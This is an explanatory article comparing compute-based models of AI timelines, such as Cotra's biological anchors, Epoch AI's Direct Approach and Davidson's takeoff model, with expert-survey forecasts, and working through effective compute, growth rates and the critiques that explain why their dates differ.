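# Reconciling compute-based and expert-judgement forecasts of AI timelines

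## Two kinds of forecast and the gap between them

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a very high level of ability, such as doing most of the intellectual work that people now do for pay. Forecasters make them in two main ways. Some build a quantitative model that extrapolates computing power, spending and research progress to estimate when these will be enough, under the model's assumptions, to train such a system. Others estimate a date or a probability directly from their knowledge of the field, either individually or in a survey. The two methods often give dates that are decades apart.

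In spring 2026, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey, forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" for 2027. The update was written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that maintains a compute-based model of AI progress.

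The two forecasts are of different events and assume different conditions. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. It could exist unreleased inside one company, whereas the panel's AGI has to be on the market. That AGI must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the year in which most of them would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. Lifland and colleagues instead assumed that nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Some of the 23 years between the two dates is therefore probably the time between one milestone and a later one, and the rest is disagreement about AI.

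### The quantities and the milestones

Compute-based forecasts start from the amount of arithmetic it takes to train an AI system, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* estimates that training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, larger than GPT-3's.

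Raw arithmetic understates progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less of it. Effective compute corrects for this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a research institute that tracks trends in the field, has the usual formula:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a developer trains a system with 10^26 FLOP, using methods that need a hundredth of the computation that a base year's methods needed for the same result. The system's effective compute is then 10^28 FLOP.

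The efficiency gain in the formula is hard to determine. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that "the same result" presupposes some measure of ability. Two modellers who pick different measures can therefore assign different effective compute to the same system. The gain may also depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds generally, no single factor converts physical compute into effective compute.

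The last quantity is the training requirement, the effective compute needed to train the AI in question. Nobody knows it, so modellers usually state it as a probability distribution. A compute-based forecast is the date when the effective compute available to developers reaches this requirement.

Many of these models aim to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, who built the best-known compute-based forecast in 2020 while at the funder Open Philanthropy, conceded in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that this definition lacks concreteness. Her model uses a proxy, the computation needed to train a single model that would bring about the transformation if people deployed many copies of it everywhere. Some surveys instead use a year of world economic growth above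 15% as the milestone. Such a model could plausibly be trained years before that growth occurs, since deployment takes time.

AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, but each forecaster here sets a different threshold for it. Samotsvety, a team with strong records in forecasting contests, forecast when a system would pass an adversarial Turing test (one where the judges try hard to tell it from a human) against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts. The panel's definition limits the cost of running the system, but Samotsvety's test does not. The Forecasting Research Institute's post sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional in its main text, but at top human performance, which is higher, in a footnote.

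### Reading a distribution over dates

A careful forecaster gives a probability for every year, of which a published date is only one summary. Take an invented forecaster, writing at the start of 2026, who gives these probabilities that AGI will have arrived:

| By the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability | 10% | 25% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

Cumulative probability is the chance that AGI arrives by a given date, so the chance that it arrives from 2036 to 2045 is 50% minus 25%, or 25%. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2045. Likewise, the 10% quantile is 2030 and the 25% quantile is 2035. The forecast has no 90% quantile this century because the forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI comes after 2100 or never.

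The most likely single year, the mode, can fall well before the median. In the table, each year from 2031 to 2035 has a 3% probability, more than in any other period, although the median is ten years later. This difference has caused confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid AI progress, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

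Assuming that AGI arrives by a given year also changes the median date. If the invented forecaster assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, every probability in the table is divided by 0.8, and the median moves from 2045 to about 2041. The expert panel's median of 2050 already includes this assumption, so it needs the opposite correction. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100, so the probability by 2050 falls from 50% to roughly 40% without the assumption. The panel's 75% quantile was 2065, which becomes roughly 60%, and a straight line between the two points would put the unconditional median at around 2057. This is rough, since the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

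Forecasts with very different medians can also nearly agree about the next few years. In a review of published timelines, using figures from around 2022, Epoch AI listed Cotra's model at 8% by 2030, with a median of 2052. It listed a model by Tom Davidson at 6% by 2030, with a median after 2100. Davidson's model treats past AI research as a series of failed trials and calculates the chance that the next trial succeeds. Choosing between the two models makes little difference to a decision that depends on the probability by 2030.

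A wide spread in a panel's forecasts can come from people who are each unsure or from people who are each fairly sure of different answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers forecasts from 339 experts, each of these accounted for about half of the variation. A pooled median may therefore be a date that few panelists would have picked.

### Models and judgements

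Epoch AI's review sorted forecasts into model-based ones, the output of an explicit model, and judgement-based ones, which come from individuals or groups without such a model fixing the answer. Its staff rated the two by different standards. For a model they estimated how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. For a forecaster they estimated how likely that person or group was to be well calibrated, so that events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time. In the review's terms a model is "prior-forming", a starting point, and a judgement is "posterior-forming", what somebody believes after taking in the models and everything else. (The model-based group is wider than the compute-based one. Davidson's trials belong to it.)

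Neither kind of forecast always gives the earlier date. In that review, Samotsvety's median of 2043 was earlier than the 2052 from Cotra's model, while a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a later date, 2059.

The division is useful but not clean, because compute-based models run mechanical calculations on numbers that people choose. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, derived the training compute requirement from several hypotheses that compare AI training with computation in nature, such as the work a human brain does. She assigned subjective probability distributions to the main quantities and chose how much weight to give each hypothesis. Her biggest source of uncertainty was the "effective horizon length", roughly how long a system has to act before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. She thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one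 second to several years. Depending on the horizon length, the median requirement for the hypotheses she trusted most ran from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP.

The same holds for the AI Futures Project's model, in which each forecaster sets the parameters separately. Daniel Kokotajlo said in the August 2026 update, "I just made guesses about the parameters and then we calculated the results." The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing, though Eli Lifland had seen the output of a simplified version before setting some of his. They then adjusted the output for what the model leaves out to reach an "all-things-considered" view. For example, Brendan Halstead's parameters gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead thought 70%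 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. The 2027 date from November is also a judgement, reached by weighing several simple extrapolations together with the main model, so it is only loosely compute-based.

Models also influence judgements, because the people making the judgements have often read the models. Holden Karnofsky, whose personal forecast appears among the judgements in Epoch AI's review, wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's method was the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines. The review lists Cotra's 2052 forecast among the models and her personal median of 2040 among the judgements, although she derived that median from the same model with revised inputs. Agreement between a judgement and a model may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods.

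### Six sources of a gap

Two forecasters can end up with different dates for any of six reasons, and usually several apply at once.

1. They are dating different events. Marius Hobbhahn, who put his own inputs into Cotra's model, reported in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI and no settled view on TAI, because he held conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy. Somebody could share all his technical views and still publish a much later date for TAI.

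2. They assume different conditions. Before August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters had not settled whether they were dating milestones as these would really appear or as they would appear if nothing but technology held them back. Some had explicitly assumed the second. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead then adopted it for all their forecasts. The panel's published question has no such clause, so panelists had to allow for regulation, wars and investors losing interest.

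3. They use different inputs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a compute-based forecast that users can adjust, has separate settings for investment, hardware price performance and algorithmic progress. Small differences in such rates compound. The best guess in Epoch AI's article on software progress is an efficiency gain of around 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Over five years the low end multiplies effective compute by 32 and the high end by about 300 million, a difference of seven orders of magnitude. Inputs also go out of date: the panelists answered in April and May 2026, months before the measurements of AI-driven acceleration that most influenced the November forecast.

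4. They assume different training requirements. Someone can accept all of Cotra's trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, insist on long horizons where she allowed for short ones, and get a much later date.

5. They disagree about feedback. AI that helps with AI research could speed up the arrival of better AI, which would then help more. Whether this loop accelerates or fizzles out matters enormously for the date. Epoch AI considers an explosive version plausible but uncertain, partly because some improvements in software may pay off only when developers also scale up training compute.

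6. They distrust the model as a whole. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method and found it useful anyway. Some of the critics could not see why anyone would put any stock in it.

The last reason differs in kind from disputes over inputs, requirements or feedback. Those disputes take place within a model, where changing a number changes the date. A forecaster who thinks compute is the wrong thing to extrapolate will not change their forecast, whatever numbers go into the model. Readers cannot tell from a date alone which kind of disagreement lies behind it. In its review, Epoch AI could not determine whether the people whose judgements differed from the models gave the methods little or no weight, or found the reasoning plausible but would have entered different numbers.

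## How a compute model turns trends into a date

Modellers usually project the effective compute that developers will be able to afford from three trends:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending means what a developer pays for one training run. Multiplying it by FLOP per dollar gives the physical training compute. For example, a developer who spends $100 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar trains with 10^26 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is the efficiency gain described earlier.

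Modellers can extrapolate all three trends from past data, but they have to estimate the training requirement from an analogy or a theory, because nobody has yet trained a transformative system. Cotra's 2020 model, usually known as "bio anchors", bases its estimate on biology.

### The six anchors

Cotra estimated the requirement for the algorithms of 2020 under six hypotheses, or anchors. Three of them start from the size of the human brain and use the same formula:

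training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. Because α is about 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data points.

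Cotra put the brain at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and F at ten times that, because she thought 2020 designs were somewhat less efficient than the brain. From the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, she got a P of about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. Her results imply that the model would need roughly 3 × 10^13 data points. If each one takes 32 subjective seconds, training takes about 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13, or 10^31 FLOP.

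The three brain-sized hypotheses differ only in H. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately. Cotra thought even answering customer-service calls would be a short-horizon problem, since a good reply depends mostly on what the caller just said. But a transformative model may also need abilities such as learning new skills quickly. Evolution selected for those abilities over whole generations, and training for them directly could take months or years of experience per data point.

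When training mixes short and long tasks, the effective horizon still depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's sketches, training covers skills with horizons from one second to 32 years. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

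The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but assumes that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Cotra was sceptical because she calculated that, if such compact models were possible, training one to pick up new video games as well as a person does would cost only a couple of million dollars, and nobody had done it.

The lifetime and evolution anchors don't use the formula. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by three orders of magnitude, partly because existing systems learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and the game-playing system AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the total computation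 animals perform per second. She treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm performing 10^4 FLOP per second and assumed 10^21 of them were alive at once, which gives 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis of the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
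| Genome | Brain-level computation, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% | 100% |

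Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability they gave to low compute requirements. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute or slightly more were enough for a transformative model, some company would presumably have built one already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values from there up to 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher values. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

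The weights are judgements about how much computation would be enough. Cotra thought it 90% likely that the amount in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, partly because AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. She gave 80% to the amount in the long-horizon anchor or less, though she could see how somebody would say one third. She gave the three lowest anchors 35% in total, which left 45% for the medium and long horizons, and she thought the medium one more likely.

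### From the requirement to a probability for each year

According to Epoch AI's explainer on the model, Cotra assumed that spending on a training run would double every two years from 2025 until one run costs 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She started the projection in 2025 because she expected spending to grow unusually quickly before then, and she chose the ceiling by looking at past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. In the model, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, down to a limit that depends on the anchor. A study of image-recognition systems had found a 44-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2018, which is about twice as fast as Cotra assumed.

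With a projection of effective compute E for each year, the rest is a weighted sum:

probability by year t = Σ (weight of anchor i) × (probability, under anchor i, that E(t) is enough)

For instance, when E reaches 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the medium-horizon anchor contributes half of its 30%, or 15 percentage points. The anchors that require less compute contribute most of their combined 35 points, and the two that require the most contribute very little. The total is then probably a little under 50%.

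The model's probability of transformative AI was 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Of the remaining 22 percentage points, 10 come from the "none of these" hypothesis, under which Cotra assumed no transformative AI this century. The other 12 cover cases where one of the anchors is right but the compute is still too expensive in 2100.

These are probabilities that some project could afford the training run if trends continue as usual, which is not quite the same as probabilities of transformative AI. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes passages in which Cotra expected the model's probabilities to be too high for dates only a few years away, since data, testing or regulation could cause delays even when the compute is cheap enough. She expected them to be too low for dates like 2075, because researchers would probably have found some other route by then.

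### How the growth rate changes the date

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the waiting time is:

years = log10(requirement ÷ effective compute today) ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

Suppose developers can afford 10^26 FLOP of effective compute today and the requirement is 10^36, a gap of ten orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3× a year, it gains 0.48 orders of magnitude annually and closes the gap in 21 years, compared with 10 years if it grows 10× a year. Multiplying Cotra's three trends gives growth of about 2.5× a year before any of them reaches its ceiling.

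| Yearly growth | Ten orders of magnitude | Thirteen orders of magnitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 25.1 years | 32.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 3× | 21.0 years | 27.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 10.0 years | 13.0 years | 3.0 years |

Faster growth makes disagreements about the compute requirement matter less. A forecaster whose requirement is a thousand times higher than another's will give a date 6.3 years later at 3× annual growth, but only 3 years later at 10×. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which is a difference of about 33 years at the combined rate of Cotra's trends and 13 years at 10×. A forecaster who expects fast growth can therefore be fairly agnostic about the anchors, at least for questions like "before or after 2045?".

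### A requirement without biology

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, derives the requirement from scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss measures how badly it predicts. As developers add compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve towards a floor, which exists because even a perfect predictor could not fully predict human writing. The distance between the loss and the floor is the average amount of evidence that each token gives to an ideal judge who is trying to tell whether a person or the model wrote the text.

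Evidence adds up as the judge reads. If the judge needs a total of B units of evidence to be confident, and each token supplies ε on average, the judge needs about B ÷ ε tokens. Halving ε therefore doubles the length of text over which the model can pass for a human writer. The forecaster picks a length, such as that of a scientific paper, at which a model that could pass for an expert would be able to do the expert's work. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to make ε low enough for the model to pass at that length.

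The estimated compute requirement is closer to an upper bound than a central estimate, because an AI could do useful research without being able to imitate a researcher's writing undetectably. Human judges also miss things an ideal judge would notice, and allowing for this lowers the requirement further.

The chosen text length plays the same role as the horizon length in Cotra's formula, but the result is much more sensitive to it. Under the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, ε falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.15. Making the text ten times longer therefore increases the compute required by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, compared with only one for a horizon ten times longer in Cotra's model. The Direct Approach doesn't rely on guesses about brains and nematodes, but it extends a fitted curve far beyond the systems used to fit it. It also assumes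 that AI systems gain ability by imitating human text, which described the systems of early 2023 better than current ones.

### Current growth rates

Effective compute is now growing much faster than Cotra assumed. The table gives recent measurements for each part of the formula.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 90% interval 4× to 6× |
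| Cost of training | 3.5× | None given |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | None given; progress comes in spurts |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3× in several estimates | Estimates range from about 3× to 60× |

The compute, cost and chip figures are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, and the interval is from another Epoch AI summary. The first three fit together well, since multiplying the growth in spending (3.5) by the improvement in chips (1.49) gives 5.2. In orders of magnitude, about three quarters of the growth in training compute comes from spending and a quarter from better chips. The chip figure is less certain than the spending figure because price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A window that started or ended a year earlier could give quite a different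 rate.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8× a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated around 3× a year from the prices of running models. They found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen by 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the part due to algorithms, they looked only at open models, which reduced the effect of changes in competition and profit margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

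The estimates measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Running costs and training costs need not fall together. For example, a developer can use extra compute to train a small model so that it will be cheap to run.

Other methods give much higher numbers. Epoch AI's own later best guess was the 10× a year mentioned earlier. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* looks at how fast the compute needed to match an existing system's ability falls. One commenter on it thought the method overstated progress for several reasons, but also thought 3× was too low. Catch-up progress is probably too generous a measure for dating transformative AI, because a developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs, while the first to reach a new level can't.

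If compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year and closes the gap of ten orders of magnitude in 8.5 years. Varying the compute figure across its interval changes this estimate only from 9.3 years to 8.0. Varying the algorithmic figure across Epoch AI's interval, from 2× to 50×, changes it from 10 years to 4.2. The date is therefore most sensitive to algorithmic progress, which is the least well-measured trend.

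None of these calculations allows for growth slowing down. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report, argued that training compute could keep growing at 4× to 5× a year until 2030, reaching about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of the time. The report projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow only 2.3× a year. Training runs could outpace the stock because a frontier run used only about 2.5% of it. But if runs grow 5× a year and the stock 2.3×, one run would need every chip in the world in less than five years. Longer training runs would delay this for a while.

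Suppose the 15× rate lasts four years and spending on training runs then stops growing. Chips and algorithms improving at their present rates would still give about 4.5× a year. The first four years cover 4.7 of the ten orders of magnitude, the remaining 5.3 take about eight years, and the gap closes after 12 years. Raising the requirement by three orders of magnitude would add 4.6 years, compared with 2.6 if the fast growth had continued. How much a disagreement about the requirement changes the date therefore depends on the growth rate around the time the gap closes.

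### Whether compute is still one number

Cotra's formula describes a single large training run. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, developers have also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, where a system practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. They use further compute for inference, which means running the finished system, and that system may reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI expects a model's lifetime inference compute to be about as large as its training compute.

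There is a reasonable case for adding all of this up as before. More reinforcement learning improves reasoning models, much as more ordinary training does. Some inference is part of training, because developers use it to generate data for the next round. *AI in 2030* also argues that new algorithms and data matter mainly as ways to use more compute.

The difficult step is linking compute to ability. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute has followed a steady long-run trend of 5× a year since 2020. In a forecasting model with a single effective-compute figure, the speed-up has to be counted as better algorithms, even though some of it comes from longer reasoning, which uses more compute each time the system runs.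 Capacity for running AI is also growing faster than general computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6× in a year while compute capacity had grown 2.6×.

If a weaker model that reasons for longer can match a stronger one that answers at once, reaching a milestone doesn't require one specific amount of training compute. Different combinations of training and running costs could reach it, and which ones count depends on how much people will pay per task. A milestone with a cost limit, like the expert panel's definition of AGI, can therefore come later than one without a limit, even if training compute grows exactly as forecast.

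Compute is still a good basis for projecting investment, chips and electricity. It is a less reliable guide to what AI will be able to do, and *AI in 2030* does not use it to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The report leaves open how much more scaling AGI would take and whether scaling would be enough without major new algorithms.

### Whether the anchors carry any information

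Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He agreed that AGI becomes possible when available hardware exceeds the hardware required, but argued that the requirement falls as people learn more about how to build minds. He said that nobody has a graph of that knowledge over time, or of how much hardware each level of knowledge requires, and that biology supplies one data point about a very different process. In his view, forecasters calculate the brain's operations per second because they can, although forecasts need a different number.

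Yudkowsky supported this with a comparison to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year when computers can draw 20 watts. The mistake is obvious because people know roughly how brains and chips each use energy. They know much less about how brains use computation, or how the first AGI would. He argued that there is a mismatch in computation too, and that this ignorance only makes it harder to see.

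Yudkowsky also argued from the history of such forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and forecast strong AI for around 2010, and others later used higher figures for the brain or for evolution. Cotra's median was 30 years away when she published it. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years off, and suspected that the model's adjustable parameters had allowed it to produce that result.

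In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky answered that the anchors are meant to bound the date of transformative AI and only loosely to estimate it. If training a huge network with known methods would work, transformative AI will probably arrive by that route or a cheaper one once somebody can afford the training. New methods can only make the date earlier. This argument holds even if the first AGI looks nothing like a 2020 network, the possibility Yudkowsky stressed most.

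Karnofsky's own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and come out with 15 years or less, so the method does not push everyone to the 30 years of Platt's law. He also thought Moravec had done rather well. Most people in 1988 would have said strong AI was nowhere in sight, and if it arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 was a good one.

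The bounding argument answers the point about unknown future methods, but it holds only if the compute-heavy route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he expected a GPT-style network, scaled up to brain size and trained in the usual way, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably be enough. Later systems have gone well past GPT-3, although developers also added reinforcement learning and made many other changes. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective found that most of the assumptions critics had challenged held up, even though the forecast date in the 2050s did not.

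Karnofsky also conceded that if someone expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, the anchors give them no reason to move their forecast later, because the anchors' date is an upper bound.

Even if we accept the anchors, they are not very informative. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praised the report's approach but doubted that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much, since the compute requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. At 2.5× growth per year, 20 orders of magnitude take 50 years, which is not far from the range a person might have given for AI before seeing any model.

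### Whether the result rests on Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist objected more narrowly that the model's answer depends on a guess about how long Moore's law, here the steady fall in the price of computation, will continue. With Cotra's full hardware projection, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is 78%. If computation becomes only about 860 times cheaper, the chance is 52%, and if it never becomes any cheaper, 34%. The writer Dan Luu repeated the argument and added that Cotra was not an expert on semiconductors. Luu at first misread the figures, thinking that only a sixfold improvement in hardware accounted for the rise from 34% to 52%, but later corrected this.

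Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report and is married to her, replied that the model should produce results like these. Going from no improvement to 860-fold is almost three orders of magnitude and adds 18 percentage points. The next four orders add another 26. Because the estimate of the computation required is spread over about 20 orders of magnitude, each tenfold drop in the cost of computation should add around five points, whatever causes it. Christiano also denied that the hardware figure was arbitrary, since physics sets an upper limit on it and ordinary industry trends set a lower one. He thought the figure made little difference to forecasts for the next 10 or 20 years.

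He is right about the arithmetic and the near term, but nostalgebraist's point matters more for the headline date than the reply suggests. Without the hardware trend, the model gives 34% by 2100, so its median falls after 2100, at least half a century later than with the trend. The trend has also turned out to matter less than either of them might have guessed, because at current rates rising spending adds about three times as many orders of magnitude to training compute each year as better chips do.

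## How spending, hardware and research progress feed one another

A model with fixed trends takes the growth of spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency as given, but AI affects all three. When AI becomes useful, customers pay for it and investors put in more money. That money pays for chips and researchers, who produce better AI, which then does part of the work of designing the next algorithms and chips. Past growth rates already include some of this feedback, and extrapolating them assumes that it will stay as strong as it was. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that develop it, which makes that assumption doubtful.

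### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added the feedback between spending, hardware and research progress to Cotra's framework. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces the rest of the model's design to economists' models of automation. Davidson asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would find the change profitable and could make it within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies needed. He dates AGI to the year in which AI could automate 100% of the tasks.

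The model starts from the same product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, which Davidson calls software. Since the three multiply, their growth rates add:

growth of effective compute = growth of spending + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of software

Davidson first estimated these rates assuming that AI did not help with research. He assumed that investment takes off once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, when companies and governments "wake up" to its value. World spending on computation then grows about 22% a year. He based hardware and software progress on past research spending and results. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had come with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while for software the figure was 1.25. If cumulative spending on software research grows 25% a year, software therefore improves by about 31% a year.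 Chip performance per dollar at first doubles every three years, then speeds up as research spending accumulates. Together, these trends add up to growth of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. For the first few years the total is nearer 0.7, because the largest training run can also take a rising share of the world's chips.

The "effective FLOP gap" is the extra effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, compared with AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of intelligence with brain size pointed to a gap of only about two. If effective compute grows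 by an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, crossing a gap of four takes eight years.

Automating some research tasks shortens the time needed to develop more capable AI. If AI does half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output as long as AI keeps up on its own tasks. AI may do far more than keep up, because there can be many more AI workers than people, but the human half limits how much that helps. Under Davidson's assumptions, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3. That is 2 to 8 times for half the tasks and 4 to 64 times for three quarters. The same formula applies to the whole economy, so automation also raises the income that pays for training runs.

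| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 |

Without automation, the full model gives a slower crossing than the simple calculation because it includes bottlenecks that the calculation omits. Adding automation makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast. The simulations vary all the inputs, and their median crossing time is shorter still, partly because a low training requirement for AGI rules out a wide gap.

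Davidson's simulations gave a median AGI date of 2043, compared with 2053 from Cotra's method. Davidson estimated that AI's own contribution to progress brings the date forward by about six years, and faster-growing training budgets by about two. With the compute requirement fixed at 10^36 FLOP and his best guesses for everything else, the date moves from 2050 to 2044. This understates the shift, because the 2050 date is for transformative AI, while the 2044 date is for the harder milestone of automating all cognitive work.

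The training requirement still matters about as much as everything Davidson added. When he replaced Cotra's distribution with one whose median was five orders of magnitude lower, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034. A wider gap also brings AGI forward if the requirement for AGI stays the same, because AI good enough to help with research then appears earlier.

Davidson described his assumptions about investment as "hacky". The model also ignores the supply of training data and the delay between developing an AI system and using it. He therefore adjusted the results by eye. His median for the crossing stayed at three years, but his 90th percentile was 20 years, compared with 12.5 years in the simulations.

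### When research speeds itself up

Davidson's projections for hardware and software rest on a standard equation from growth economics, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For software it is:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is research input and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, since some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

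growth rate of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

If only people do research, R doesn't depend on A, and growth slows unless laboratories keep hiring. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. Then R = k·A for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes c·k^λ·A^(λ−β). This rises with A only if λ is greater than β. If β is greater, growth slows because each improvement adds too little research to offset the increasing difficulty of further improvements.

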